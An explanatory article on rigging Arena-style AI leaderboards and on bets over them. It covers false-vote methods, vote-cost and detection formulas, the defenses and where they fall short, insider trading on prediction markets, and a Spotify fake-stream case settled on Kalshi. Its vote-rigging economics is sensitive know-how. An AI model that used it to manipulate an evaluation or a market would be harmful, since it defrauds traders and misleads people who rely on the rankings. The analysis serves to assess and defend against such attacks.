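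Fleisig and colleagues explain the weakness by comparing Bradley-Terry rankings with the Borda count, an election rule in which each voter ranks all the candidates and a candidate gets a point for every rival ranked below it. Voters can help their favorite by ranking its closest rival last, even if they think the rival is second best. Similarly, a voter on a leaderboard can help model A by voting for model C over A's rival B, even if they think B's answer is better.

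They also tested which models were easiest to move in the rankings with false votes. The best predictor was the number of rivals scoring up to 50 points above the target model. On Arena's main text leaderboard in November 2026, the top 15 models were within 34 points of each other, so a model just below them would have had many rivals within 50 points.

Two other methods in the paper involve no false votes. One is to flood the leaderboard with questions that suit the target model and then vote honestly. Reka Core, for example, rose from 33rd place to 18th when the researchers added battles in Hungarian. But they added copies of existing battles, and accepted any language with at least 20 of them, so a model that had won a few Hungarian battles by luck would have those wins counted hundreds of times. Models whose best language had fewer battles did tend to gain more, as one would expect if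 luck inflated the results. Luck probably doesn't explain all of the gains, because sorting questions by broad traits such as creativity or math still produced gains of up to 14 places.

The other method is to enter ten copies of a different model, chosen because it does well against the target's rivals and badly against the target. This raised the target by up to 15 places, though usually by between one and seven. An ordinary voter can't do this because Arena has to accept the copies, but developers who enter clones of their own models raise a related problem. The paper's most striking figure, a rise of 45 places, comes from combining copies with chosen questions, so it isn't evidence about false voting. It is also unusual, since only nine models gained more than ten places this way.

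### Close rankings can change without an attacker

The top models on a leaderboard can be so close that a few honest votes decide their order. In *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025) looked for the smallest number of votes whose removal would change which model was first. Checking every combination of votes would take far too long, so they estimated how much each vote contributed to the gap between two models, removed the most influential ones and recalculated the scores exactly to confirm the change.

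Removing two votes from a set of 57,477 Arena votes changed which model ranked first. In both votes, one version of GPT-4 had lost to a much weaker model, ranked 43rd in one case and 45th in the other. Without those losses, that version overtook another version of GPT-4 to take first place.

The researchers ran the same check on other data, including basketball results.

| Data | Votes or games removed to change first place | Total |
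|---|---|---|
| Arena, human votes | 2 | 57,477 |
| Arena, votes by an AI judge | 9 | 49,938 |
| NBA basketball | 17 | 109,892 |
| Vision Arena (questions about images) | 28 | 29,845 |
| MT-bench, human votes | 92 | 3,355 |

Huang, Shen and colleagues suggest that MT-bench's ranking is more stable because its 80 questions were carefully written and experts judged the answers. But MT-bench also compares only six models, and a ranking with wider gaps between models is harder to overturn regardless of who judges. The basketball result supports this second explanation, since determining who won a game doesn't require expert judges.

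The researchers found the two votes by searching for the most damaging ones to remove. Removing two at random would almost never have changed the leader. Their result shows that two versions of GPT-4 were practically tied and that the choice of which to list first was close to arbitrary, not that Arena's scores are meaningless. Careless voting can also change the ranks of models that aren't tied. In a case study they cite, replacing 10% of the votes with random ones moved two models by as many as five places.

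A rigger can't delete other people's votes, so *A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation* (Oyarhoseini, Lin and Karimi, 2026) compares removing votes with adding them and reversing their results. On the same 57,477 votes, changing the top model took three reversals, five removals or nine additions. The earlier study had done it with two removals, so these numbers show how many changes are enough, not the fewest needed. Adding votes is the closest to actual rigging, but the method could add votes between any two models, whereas a real voter has to take the pairs that Arena offers.

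In another test, pairs arrived one at a time and the rigger could only accept or skip each one. Moving a model into or out of a chosen group at the top took about 74 votes on average, compared with 92 for the method of Min and colleagues. The datasets had between 278 and 109,892 comparisons and included sports results, so the averages are weak evidence about Arena as a whole.

Small changes have much less effect when the ranking takes error bars into account. Oyarhoseini and colleagues found that raising one model far enough above its neighbor to stop their 95% error bars overlapping took about 13 times as many changes on average as reversing their order. In the Arena data, swapping the models in 22nd and 23rd place took two removals, and separating their error bars as well took 19. Readers who check Arena's rank spread are therefore harder to mislead than those who look only at the rank,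 but a prediction market that pays on first place alone lacks that protection.

### How defenses raise the cost

Arena already had several defenses when Huang, Nasr and colleagues contacted it. They included bot protection from the internet company Cloudflare, limits on how much one user could vote, and checks for malicious users. During the collaboration it began adding logins and reCAPTCHA, Google's test for distinguishing people from bots. To compare such defenses, Huang, Nasr and colleagues wrote the cost of an attack as

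$$\text{cost} = \left\lceil \frac{N}{m} \right\rceil c_{\text{account}} + N\,c_{\text{action}} + c_{\text{setup}}$$

where *N* is the number of actions the rigger takes, *m* is the number that one account can take before Arena blocks it, and the three *c* terms are the costs of an account, of an action, and of preparing to recognize the models. The half-brackets mean rounding up to a whole number of accounts. An action can be either a vote or a battle, depending on which of them the defense restricts.

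Without any defenses, an attacker needs only one account and each action costs almost nothing. The main expense is then the setup, which the researchers put at no more than 440 dollars. That figure never applied to Arena itself, because the site has always had some protection.

A login raises the cost of each account, particularly if it requires a phone number or an established social media profile. Honest users already have these, so they pay nothing, although some may behave differently once they are no longer anonymous. A limit on each account's activity lowers *m*. If each account could start only 50 battles, the 206,000 battles that took Claude 3.5 Sonnet to first place would require 4,120 accounts. The two defenses work best together, because a limit is useless if new accounts are free, and an expensive account is no obstacle if the attacker needs only one.

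Bot checks raise the cost of each action because a rigger has to pay a service to solve them. Arena could also refuse to count votes on reused questions. The researchers estimate that preparing a new question would cost a rigger about $2.20. New questions for the same move to first place would cost about $6,900 if only the 3,127 false votes need them, and about $453,000 if every battle does. But Min and colleagues found that their program could still recognize models from answers to questions it had not seen, so the true cost could be much lower than either figure.

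Another defense is to look for voters whose choices are unlike other people's. Huang, Nasr and colleagues calculate how likely a normal voter would be to make a given series of choices, *x*₁ to *xₙ*, and turn this into a score:

$$T = -2\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ln P(x_i \mid \text{normal voter})$$

One defense gives each voter a score that rises as their choices become less likely. It then simulates many normal voters and flags anyone whose score fewer than 1% of them would reach. This catches a rigger who votes at random whenever the target model is absent, but not one who follows the public ranking in those battles. To detect the second kind of rigger, Arena could publish slightly altered scores and watch for voters who follow the errors, though larger alterations would make the public leaderboard less accurate.

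Min and colleagues tested some of these defenses against their own rigging methods. Suspending accounts that gave the same response 100 times in a row removed 80% of the gain from the simplest form of rigging. Mixing in some ordinary votes lowered the detection rate of the check for unusual voters to 20% and reduced the rigger's gain in rank by less than 15%. They also tried throwing out every vote in which a model with more than a 70% predicted chance of winning had lost. Their rigger still gained at least six places, compared with nine or ten under the mildest version of the filter. Such a filter would also throw out many honest votes, because a model with a 70% chance of winning should lose 30% of the time.

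Fleisig and colleagues propose looking for accounts whose votes always help the same model, since honest votes should sometimes hurt it. They also propose stopping users from viewing many battles without voting. This would hinder a rigger who skips battles until a particular model appears, though perhaps not by much, because in simulations by Huang, Nasr and colleagues, voting at random in the other battles worked about as well as skipping them. Fleisig and colleagues also suggest countering floods of questions that favor one model by sorting questions into groups and giving each group equal weight. They have worked out a version of the Bradley-Terry model in which each additional similar battle counts for less, but have not tested it.

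Their last proposal borrows from the election rule used in Nauru, where a voter's first choice gets one point, the second a half, the third a third, and so on. On a leaderboard, the rule gives more weight to wins by strong models. With their preferred setting, the largest gain from entering copies of another model fell from 15 places to 8, but the average gain rose slightly, from 2.74 places to 2.81. They did not test whether the rule reduces the effect of false votes.

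None of these defenses would stop an attacker with enough money. Huang, Nasr and colleagues concede that a rich attacker could hire many real people to vote, each of whom would look like an ordinary user. But the defenses can make rigging the leaderboard cost more than it is worth.

### Today's leaderboard

Nobody has published an estimate of what it would cost to change the rankings on Arena's current leaderboard. The simulations use votes on models from 2024 and earlier, and Arena's main text ranking had 9.2 million votes by November 2026. The estimates of false votes also don't account for the live site's defenses. For ethical reasons, Fleisig and colleagues chose not to test their methods there. In January 2025 the Arena team said it knew of no attempts to manipulate the ranking, though later that year someone claimed to have rigged it for a bet.

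Fleisig and colleagues found that the number of false votes needed for a given gain grows in proportion to the number of real ones. The Bradley-Terry model implies this, because counting every real vote ten times would leave the scores unchanged but make each false vote a tenth as powerful. If the 2% of votes that moved a model up two or three places in their data also applied to the 9.2 million, a rigger would need about 185,000 votes. However, they tested the pattern only up to about 200,000 votes, and they reached that size by reusing votes from the original 100,000.

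For a recently released model, the total is probably the wrong number to use. What matters more is how many votes that model and its closest rivals have. Suppose a model has won half of its *n* battles and a rigger adds *k* false wins. Its win rate rises by about *k*/2*n*. Closing November's 7-point gap between first and second place takes about one percentage point, so

$$\frac{k}{2n} \approx 0.01, \qquad k \approx 0.02\,n.$$

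For a model with 10,000 votes, that is about 200 false wins. If the model already won 70% of its battles, each extra win would add less and the number would be closer to 280. These rough figures are consistent with the simulation in which 696 false votes, or 3.5% of the model's total, moved it from second place to first. New models also tend to appear in more battles, so a rigger looking for one would find it sooner.

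All 200 votes would have to get past Arena's checks, and outsiders can't tell how many attempts that would take. They also don't know exactly how often a given model will appear, since Arena says it adjusts the pairings to protect the leaderboard's integrity. Arena could find out by repeating the simulations on a private copy of its current votes, with its current defenses switched on.

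## Bets on which AI model ranks first

Two prediction markets, Polymarket and Kalshi, let people trade contracts on which AI model will be first on Arena's text leaderboard at the end of the month. Someone who has bet on the ranking could therefore profit from false votes on Arena within weeks. Kalshi is a regulated US exchange. Polymarket records its trades on a public blockchain, so anyone can see what an account bought, though usually not who owns it.

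### What the contracts pay on

Polymarket's contracts name companies. A "yes" on Google pays one dollar if any eligible Google model is first when Polymarket checks the leaderboard. Kalshi's Arena contracts name single models, so a trader who picks Gemini 4 Carbon loses if Gemini 4 Argon, another Google model, overtakes it. Kalshi also offers contracts on LiveBench, a benchmark with a fixed scoring procedure and no voting. Those pay on the company whose model has the highest average coding score.

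| | Polymarket, Arena | Kalshi, Arena | Kalshi, LiveBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each contract names | A company | A model | A company |
| Check on December 31, 2026 | Noon Eastern time | 10 a.m. Eastern time | 10 a.m. Eastern time |
| Deciding figure | Rank | Rank (UB) | Coding Average |
| Style control | Off | Off | Does not apply |
| Ties | Higher unrounded Arena score, then alphabetical order of companies | Higher Arena score, then more votes, then earlier release | Tied companies split the dollar |
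| Later corrections | No rule | Kalshi ignores them | Kalshi ignores them |

The Polymarket terms come from its year-end contract, which Struct's *Which company has best AI model end of 2026?* reproduces. The Kalshi terms come from the exchange's own documents, *TOPMODEL* and *CODINGMODEL*. Kalshi's document on the Arena contract does not mention style control, but DeFi Rate's *Google leads the race for November's best AI model* (2026) reports that both exchanges use the leaderboard with style control off.

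Arena's style control setting adjusts scores for the length and formatting of answers, because voters tend to favor long answers with many bullet points. The bets are settled using the version of the leaderboard with this setting off, which gives a model tuned to please voters, as Meta's experimental Maverick was, its best chance of ranking first.

Kalshi's use of "Rank (UB)" does not guard against random error, because the model with the highest Arena score wins even if it leads by a single point. UB stands for upper bound, and the column appears to be the best rank in Arena's rank spread. Several models can share first place on that measure if their error bars overlap, and Kalshi breaks the tie by Arena score. The model with the highest score is always among those tied, because no rival's error bar can lie entirely above its own.

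Kalshi must settle its contracts no later than the day after it checks the leaderboard, unless it opens a review before paying out. If Arena found and deleted a batch of false votes on January 2, the correction would come too late for Kalshi's December contracts. Someone rigging the votes would need the false ranking to last only until Kalshi settles. Under Polymarket's rules, the exchange waits for the leaderboard to return if there is an outage, but the rules don't cover a ranking that turns out to be wrong.

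Other contracts have used different rules for the same leaderboard. Kalshi's *TOPAI*, which covers whether a company reaches first place on any day before a deadline, pays nothing for a tie, while a 2025 Polymarket contract preserved by Struct would have paid for one. Polymarket has also run contracts with style control on, including one for December 2025 shown in Accrue's *Which company has top AI model end of December?*. A trader who wants to rig a bet can choose the contract that needs the smallest change to the leaderboard.

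The LiveBench contracts don't depend on votes that could be rigged, and LiveBench rewrites its questions from time to time so that models can't simply memorize the answers. Sun Media's *AI編碼模型王座爭奪戰 Kalshi與專家對冠軍看法分歧* (August 2026) reported that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 led the coding table with 85.99, about two points ahead of OpenAI's best model. Traders were bidding nearly 60 cents for the Anthropic contract, while a panel of eight gave the company a median chance of 35%. The panel also gave a 9.5% chance that a company without a contract would win, in which case all nine "yes" contracts would pay nothing.

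### How much people trade

Trading on the Arena contracts peaked in the winter of 2025–26 and has since fallen sharply, according to figures DeFi Rate collected from the two exchanges.

| Month | Polymarket volume | Kalshi volume |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | $36.3 million | $471,000 |
| February 2026 | $22.5 million | $3.2 million |
| June 2026 | $22.3 million | $56,000 |
| August 2026 | $3.3 million | $155,000 |
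| October 2026 | $4.2 million | $97,000 |

By November 24, the two exchanges' November contracts had reached about $1.95 million in combined trading volume. Trading volume overstates the money at risk, because a contract that changes hands five times counts five times. Kalshi's figures also count each contract at its full one-dollar payout, even if the buyer paid a few cents. An essay in Asterisk (2026) found only $25 million of trading on questions about which lab would have the top model, in a study of markets up to March 2026, so it must have counted fewer markets or measured volume differently.

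Contracts other than the monthly ones often trade very little. A Polymarket contract on the top model for one day in April 2026, with style control on, attracted $1,182 from 35 traders, according to Struct's *Will any other model be the top AI model on April 24*.

### What a rigged result would be worth

A trader's expected profit depends on the number of contracts, *n*, the price paid for each, *m*, and the chance that they pay out, *q*:

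$$E[\text{profit}] = n\,(q - m)$$

Suppose a model's contract costs 20 cents and the model really has a 20% chance of finishing first. A trader who spends $10,000 gets 50,000 contracts with an expected payout of $10,000, so the expected profit is zero. If the trader can raise the model's chance to 70%, the expected payout rises to $35,000:

$$50{,}000 \times (0.70 - 0.20) = \$25{,}000$$

The trader still has a 30% chance of losing the whole $10,000, and a 70% chance that the contracts pay $50,000, for a profit of $40,000. The cost of rigging the ranking, the exchange's fees and the expected penalty all come out of the $25,000 expected profit. In the vote-rigging studies, the estimated cost of the new questions needed to move one model to first place ranged from $6,900 to $453,000, depending on which battles needed them. The trade would make money on average at the low end of that range and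 lose a great deal at the high end.

This sum assumes that other people will sell 50,000 contracts at 20 cents. In practice a few sellers offer contracts at the lowest price, others want more, and a large buyer has to work up through their offers. Here is an invented example:

| Price | Contracts bought | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| 20 cents | 10,000 | $2,000 |
| 25 cents | 10,000 | $2,500 |
| 35 cents | 10,000 | $3,500 |
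| 45 cents | 4,444 | $2,000 |
| Total | 34,444 | $10,000 |

The average price is now 29 cents. With a 70% chance of winning, the contracts are worth about $24,100, so the expected profit is $14,100 instead of $25,000. Each additional dollar spent would add less profit, and any contract bought above 70 cents would lose money on average. A sudden jump in the price could also make other traders look more closely at the leaderboard.

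Real markets can be thinner than this. Orrery's *Will xAI have the best AI model at the end of December* shows a Polymarket contract with $29,700 in total trading by July 29, 2026, and $35,100 in open orders. A $10,000 purchase would have equaled a third of that trading total. On Kalshi, 50,000 contracts would have been about half of October's trading in all the listed models combined. Polymarket's monthly contracts could absorb the purchase more easily, at least in a month when the result was still uncertain.

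Kalshi's terms also set a "position accountability level" of $25,000 per contract for each member. On US exchanges, this is normally a threshold at which the exchange can question a trader or order them to stop adding to a position, rather than a fixed cap. The trader in the example would be below that level if Kalshi counted the $10,000 cost, and well above it if Kalshi counted the $50,000 payout.

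Rigging a bet on a long shot takes much less money. On November 24, Anthropic's Polymarket contract for the end of the month stood at 1.45 cents, so $1,000 would have bought about 69,000 contracts if enough people were selling. Each percentage point that a rigger added to Anthropic's chance would then have been worth $690. But the contract was cheap because Google had the top three models, with scores of 1,539, 1,528 and 1,523, which put Anthropic's best model at least 16 points behind. Closing that gap for a model with 10,000 votes would have taken at least about 460 false wins, all of which had to get past Arena's checks within a week.

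### The unconfirmed claim of early 2025

In early 2025 an anonymous Reddit user claimed to have rigged Arena votes and made between $10,000 and $15,000 from bets on the ranking in two markets. Nobody has confirmed the claim.

Polymarket's prices allowed a profit of that size. Mousterou (2025) recorded the market's odds on January 3, 2025 for the top AI model at the end of that month, with Gemini at 83% and ChatGPT at 13%. At 13 cents each, a trader could have bought about 11,500 ChatGPT contracts for $1,500 and made $10,000 if ChatGPT had finished first. These odds don't show which contracts the Reddit user held.

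Arena denied that the votes would have worked. It pointed to its protections against automated voting and said that users might not notice when it filtered out their votes. The post later disappeared, and another Reddit user said Arena had requested its removal.

Neither account is convincing by itself. The Reddit user may have invented the story, and even a genuine record of winning trades would not show that false votes caused the result. The user might have bet on a model that was going to win anyway, while Arena discarded the votes. But Arena had an interest in denying the story, and commenters noticed that it described its defenses in general terms without saying that it had found and blocked these particular votes. Its request to remove the post also made the claim harder for outsiders to examine.

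Arena could settle most of this by using its own records to identify the suspicious votes, check whether they counted, and recalculate the ranking at the deadline without them. Polymarket's public ledger would show whether an account made the profits. Until someone does these checks, the episode is evidence that people had thought of the scheme by early 2025, but only weak evidence that it succeeded.

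### Employees who know the answer

People inside AI companies can make money on these markets without manipulating the leaderboard. In early 2026 OpenAI dismissed an employee who, according to an internal message from its executive Fidji Simo, "used confidential OpenAI information in connection with external prediction markets". Slashdot's *OpenAI Fires an Employee For Prediction Market Insider Trading*, which quotes a *Wired* report, adds that OpenAI did not name the employee or describe the trades. The trades may not have involved a leaderboard.

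The same report describes how Unusual Whales, a financial data company, flagged 77 positions in 60 Polymarket accounts as suspected insider trades on OpenAI events. In the 40 hours before OpenAI launched its browser, 13 new accounts bet a total of $309,486 on the right outcome. In December 2025, The Information found four accounts that had made more than $13,000 by betting that OpenAI would release a new model by December 13. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 on December 11.

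These patterns are suspicious but hard to interpret without knowing how many new accounts made similar bets and lost. Anyone who searches thousands of accounts for well-timed wins will find some that were lucky. The 13 browser accounts are harder to explain as luck because they appeared together and bet so much, though they could all belong to one confident trader.

The criminal case against a Google software engineer is much better documented, although it concerns search rankings rather than AI models. Prosecutors unsealed charges of commodities fraud, wire fraud and money laundering against him on May 27, 2026. In *Google Employee Charged With Insider Trading*, the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York alleges that he used confidential Google data to bet on Polymarket between October 15 and December 4, 2025, risking about $2.75 million and making about $1.2 million.

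The bets were on Google's "Year in Search", an annual list of the top trending searches. According to the law firm Sidley's *Prediction Market "Insider Trading" Revisited*, he allegedly first bet that the musician Kendrick Lamar would be the most-searched person, then switched to the singer d4vd after Google's internal data changed. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission, the US derivatives regulator, sued him the same day.

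The government's legal theory is fairly new. In July 2025 an appeals court threw out the wire fraud conviction of a former executive of OpenSea, a marketplace for digital collectibles, who had traded on knowledge of what its homepage would feature. The court held that confidential information counts as property under the wire fraud law only if it has economic value to the business. Prosecutors in the Google case therefore emphasize how much the search list is worth to Google's advertising. The commodities charge doesn't require proof that the information was property, but Sidley doubts that bets on search results easily qualify as "swaps", the financial contracts on which the regulator's claim depends.

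Law360's *Defense Gears Up To Fight Polymarket Insider Trading Case* reports that defense lawyers told the judge about several arguments they were considering. On September 2, 2026, they filed a motion to dismiss the charges, which remain allegations, according to Slashdot's *Google Engineer Accused of Polymarket Insider Trading Says He Was Just Gambling* (2026).

If courts uphold the prosecution's approach, it would probably apply at least as well to an employee of an AI developer who bet on a leaderboard. The private test score of an unreleased flagship model looks more like a trade secret than a homepage schedule does. It would still be unclear whether a bet on that model's rank counts as a swap.

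### Employees who can change the answer

Prosecutors allege that the Google engineer knew the result of the search list and bet on it, not that he altered the list. An employee who helps decide when a developer submits a model to Arena could both know the likely result and bring it about.

Suppose the leading model has a score of 1,539, and a rival developer expects from private tests that its next model will score about 1,550. Traders don't know the model is ready and put the rival's chance of being first at the end of December at 20%. The rival's real chance might be 70% if the model goes on the leaderboard on December 28, but is close to zero if it goes up on January 4. An employee with some say over the date could buy "yes" contracts and argue for the earlier launch, or buy "no" contracts and ask for another week of checks.

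Either choice could look like ordinary business. The employee would need no false votes or copies of the model, and would not break Arena's rules on submissions. Under the condition for when gaming pays, the cost is almost nothing and the chance of detection is low. Buying contracts while knowing the private score would already be insider trading, and moving the launch to win the bet would also be outcome manipulation.

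A new release can change which bets win. Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4.6 on February 5, 2026, and it was first on Arena by the next day, according to DeFi Rate's *Predictions on Best AI Model for April* (2026). In early November 2025, traders on Kalshi gave Gemini 2.5 Pro about a 50% chance. Then Google released Gemini 3 Pro, which took its place. A bet on Google would have won on Polymarket with either model, but on Kalshi the launch date determined which of the two models paid out.

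Smaller decisions, such as which versions of a model to submit and under which names, can also affect which Kalshi contract pays. In February 2026, for example, Claude Opus 4.6 had one contract for its standard version and another for its "thinking" version, which reasons for longer before answering. In July, September and October 2026, every model that Kalshi had listed lost.

A company would be foolish to move a major launch for a $25,000 bet, since the launch matters far more to its business. The risk comes from individuals, who may find $25,000 a lot of money and may only have to influence a date by a few days. Most launches involve many people, which limits what one person can do. There is no public evidence that anyone has timed a model's release for a bet, and OpenAI has not disclosed whether its dismissed employee could influence the events in question.

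Arena's staff have similar power because they decide when to update the leaderboard, which votes to exclude and how to adjust the statistical model. Kalshi's contracts ban trading by employees of the source agency and by anyone with important non-public information. Both bans appear on Solflare's pages for a related Arena bet, *Which AI will be the first to hit 1550 on Text Arena?*, and for the LiveBench bet, *Which AI company will have the best coding model*. Only the second ban covers developers' employees, so an exchange has to find out what they knew.

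### Why informed traders can't correct a rigged result

The usual argument for prediction markets is that they reward people for information. Someone who knows that a contract is too cheap can buy it, which moves the public price closer to the truth. Scholars including Kenneth Arrow and Daniel Kahneman argued in 2007 that such markets could "substantially improve public and private decision-making", according to the Asterisk essay. On this view, even insider trading has a benefit because it makes the price more accurate, though the people on the other side of the trade lose money.

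The benefit seems small for AI rankings. The essay's author built Google's current internal prediction market and describes himself as an optimist about such markets, but he judges the AI contracts too low in quality to help anyone choose a model, a supplier or a policy. He objects to their short time spans and to the use of Arena to decide which model is best. Across both exchanges, he also found no significant link between trading volume and accuracy in markets lasting less than 90 days, which would include the monthly AI contracts.

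Defenders also answer the fear of manipulation by citing the economists Robin Hanson and Ryan Oprea, who argued that someone who tries to distort a price ends up subsidizing better-informed traders. Suppose a model has a 40% chance of finishing first, and its developer buys contracts at 60 cents to make it look like the favorite. An informed trader who sells to the developer can expect to gain 20 cents per contract, so the developer loses $2,000 on average if it buys 10,000 contracts. The prospect of this profit encourages others to research the question, so the attempt can even make the price more accurate.

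The argument depends on informed traders having enough money to respond. *Manipulation in Prediction Markets* (Smart, Mark and colleagues, 2026) simulates an election market with one very rich, biased trader. That trader could shift the price only temporarily, but the shift was larger when the trader held more of the market's money. It lasted longer when the other traders learned slowly or copied the market price. A thinly traded contract on an AI ranking is therefore easier to distort than a heavily traded one, but distorting it still costs the manipulator money.

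Changing the result is different, because it makes the manipulator's bet correct. The trader from the earlier example buys at 20 cents and then raises the model's chance to 70%:

| | Pushing the price | Changing the result |
|---|---|---|
| Price the manipulator pays | 60 cents | 20 cents |
| Chance that the contract pays | 40% | 70% |
| Manipulator's expected profit per contract | −20 cents | +50 cents |
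| Other side's expected profit per contract | +20 cents | −50 cents |

Here the informed traders provide the subsidy. Those who sold at 20 cents were right about the model and about how honest users would vote, but they lose an average of $25,000 on 50,000 contracts. Better research into the models would not have helped them. The simulation by Smart and colleagues can't represent this case, because its true outcome moves at random and nothing traders do affects it.

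Traders can protect themselves if they expect rigging. If they think there is a 10% chance that someone will raise the model's chance from 20% to 70%, the fair price becomes

$$0.9 \times 20 + 0.1 \times 70 = 25 \text{ cents.}$$

At that price sellers break even on average, but it has risen by 5 cents without any change in the model, so it is now partly a forecast of cheating. Some honest traders would also leave a market where the other side might control the result. That would reduce what a rigger could win, but it would also leave fewer people to correct ordinary mistakes in the price.

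Traders who stand to lose money also have a reason to look for false votes and report them to Arena. On Kalshi, reporting helps them only if Arena corrects the ranking before Kalshi checks it, or if Kalshi opens a review before paying out.

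## Faked Spotify streams and a Kalshi market

In June 2026, Kalshi paid out bets on a music chart that fake plays had changed, and Spotify corrected the chart only after the winners had their money. Nobody has confirmed a rigged bet on an AI leaderboard.

The song was "Earrings" by Malcolm Todd, an American pop-rock singer. It first appeared on a 2024 mixtape. After it caught on again on TikTok, Todd's label sent it to US pop radio in April 2026. According to Music Business Worldwide's *Spotify slashes streams of hit song after suspicious activity* (2026), it had spent weeks in the top five of Spotify's daily US chart without reaching first place.

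### From the jump to the correction

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| Sunday, June 28 | "Earrings" is fourth on the daily US chart |
| Monday, June 29 | Its US streams rise by nearly 70% and it takes first place |
| Tuesday, June 30 | Caleb Davies, a prediction market trader, writes on X that this "appears to be blatant fraud" |
| Wednesday, July 1 | Spotify removes more than 500,000 streams and the song drops to fourth, after Kalshi has paid the winners |
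| Thursday, July 2 | News outlets report that Spotify wants its logo off Kalshi and Polymarket |

The 70% rise and the half-million fake streams are consistent if the song normally had a little over 700,000 US streams a day. Its total on June 29 would then have been about 1.2 million, two fifths of them fake. Garbage Day's *Spotify And Kalshi Are Fighting Over Whether Malcolm Todd Has Fans* found the same jump on Kworb, a site that keeps Spotify's original figures, and almost all of the extra streams came from the United States.

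That makes the US chart the likely target. Bland (2026), in *Kalshi Trader Accuses Others of Manipulating Spotify Charts With Fake Streams*, names the global chart, but the other detailed accounts agree on the US one. The difference matters to bettors because Kalshi runs separate US and global markets that can have different winners (Kalshi, *Spotify Markets*).

### Which bet paid, and how much

Reports also differ on what people had bet on. Music Business Worldwide describes a market on the most-streamed song of June, while Gil (2026), in *Spotify Removes Fraudulent Streams Amid Suspicious Kalshi Bets*, describes one on which artists would have a No. 1 song during the month. Gil is almost certainly right, because according to the brokerage Robinhood's listing for the contract, *Who will have a #1 song on Spotify USA in June*, an artist wins by having the top song on any daily US chart in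 June.

The prices fit this rule. When Robinhood listed Todd at 27 cents, it had Ella Langley at 73 cents, Drake at 71 and Taylor Swift at 66. Traders would not pay $2.37 for those four contracts if only one of them could pay a dollar. Half a million plays were also enough to win a single day, but they would have added only about 2% to the song's June total, which is very little help to a song that had trailed others for weeks.

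Todd's price had fallen a long way by the last week of June. The Next Web's *Spotify pushes back on Kalshi and Polymarket* (2026) puts his chance that week at about 2.5% and the payout at around 20 times the stake. Benzinga's *Spotify Deleted 500,000 Fake Malcolm Todd Streams* gives a chance below 3% and a payout of roughly 30 times. Each winning contract pays one dollar, so the payout per dollar staked is one divided by the price:

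| Price paid | Payout per dollar staked, before fees |
|---|---|
| 2.5 cents | $40 |
| 3 cents | $33 |
| 5 cents | $20 |
| 27 cents | $3.70 |

Benzinga's two figures are roughly consistent, but The Next Web's are not. A payout of 20 times the stake would be right for someone who paid an average of 5 cents, perhaps because a large order had used up the cheapest offers. Only Kalshi's trading records would show what the winners paid.

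The market attracted about $3 million in trading, according to a Bloomberg figure that several outlets repeat. Trading volume overstates the money at risk, and the market covered many artists besides Todd, so $3 million is not what the winners made.

Even a small bet could have paid for a lot of fake streams. Suppose a trader spent $1,000 on Todd at 2.5 cents and got 40,000 contracts. If fake streams raised his chance from 2.5% to nearly 100%, they added about $39,000 to the expected payout. Spread over 500,000 streams, this is

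$$\frac{40{,}000 \times (1 - 0.025)}{500} = \$78 \text{ per thousand streams.}$$

Ignoring fees and the risk of a penalty, the scheme would have been profitable at any lower price for streams. The Fader's *Kalshi users are botting streams now* (2026) calls fake streams comparatively cheap but doesn't give a price.

Waiting until late June also made the bet cheaper. The price tends to fall as the month runs out because reaching No. 1 without fake streams becomes less likely, but someone buying streams needs just one day. At the earlier price of 27 cents, the same $1,000 would have bought only about 3,700 contracts.

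### Why the correction came too late

The fake streams only had to keep "Earrings" on top until Kalshi settled the contract. Monday's chart was out by Tuesday, when Davies complained about it, and Spotify's corrected figures appeared on Wednesday. Robinhood says payment usually follows within an hour after a contract resolves.

Under *RANKLIST*, Kalshi's general terms for bets on published rankings, a contract expires early once the event has happened. A "yes" could therefore become final on any day in June, but a "no" only at the end of the month. Later revisions don't count, as with Kalshi's contracts on AI rankings. *STREAMRANK*, Kalshi's terms for streaming charts, contains the same provisions, so a late correction would not have changed the outcome under either document.

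There are good reasons to make a settlement final. Winners may have withdrawn their money or bet it on something else, and a company can revise its figures months later. Reversing the payments would have taken money from anyone who had bought bots, but also from people who had done nothing wrong, such as someone who bought Todd at 27 cents because they liked the song.

Because the settlement was final, traders who had bet against Todd bore the whole loss. A trader who had sold "yes" on Todd for 2.5 cents lost 97.5 cents per contract, even though the corrected chart showed they had been right about June 29. The Fader thought Kalshi would probably reimburse these traders. Kalshi would then have had to cover the refunds itself or try to recover the money from the winners.

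Waiting two more days to settle would have been enough in this case, but not if Spotify had taken two weeks to find the fake streams. Every extra day also ties up honest traders' money. How long an exchange should wait depends on how quickly the publisher usually catches errors, which Spotify knows better than Kalshi does.

### The trader who noticed

Davies had a head start because he analyzes Spotify's figures every day to place his own bets, which have earned him an estimated $1.2 million. He calculated that the rise was an "11.24 sigma event" compared with other changes from a Sunday to a Monday, with odds of one in 77 octillion. Sigma is the standard deviation, a measure of how much a figure normally varies. If the changes follow a normal distribution, the chance of one at least this large is

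$$P(Z \geq 11.24) \approx 1.3 \times 10^{-29},$$

or about one in 77 octillion, so his arithmetic is correct. The assumption behind it is much less secure. Songs do sometimes jump after a television appearance or a viral video, and a normal distribution makes no allowance for such days. The calculation was a very good reason to investigate, but the odds of an honest surge were nowhere near as small as one in 77 octillion.

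Davies took the complaint to both companies. Spotify investigated and confirmed artificial streaming. Kalshi's head of enforcement, Robert DeNault, replied that only Spotify could tell whether bots were involved, and suggested that Kalshi's traders might have been copying trades on Polymarket. Davies pointed out that Polymarket's market for that chart had no contract on Todd.

Betting gave someone a reason to check the chart closely, and he found the fraud within about a day. Tarek Mansour makes a similar argument in *Kalshi CEO says prediction markets can catch insider trading* (Stephanie, 2026), saying that transparent trading helps expose insider dealing. In the "Earrings" case, though, the public stream counts revealed the fraud. Anyone could have analyzed them without a prediction market, but few outsiders would compare thousands of daily figures without money at stake.

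Bettors are also unreliable at policing manipulation. A trader who is about to lose has a reason to allege fraud even if there was none, so someone with better data has to check the claim. Davies could spot this manipulation because the rise in streams was so large. If a rise of 70% was 11.24 standard deviations above an average change of about zero, one standard deviation was about 6%, and a 10% boost to a song just behind the leader would have looked like normal daily variation.

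### What nobody has shown

Spotify has confirmed that the streams were artificial but has not said who caused them, as Complete Music Update's *Spotify zaps half a million streams* notes. No public evidence shows that a Kalshi trader bought them, although The Fader's headline states this allegation as fact. Nothing implicates Todd or his label either.

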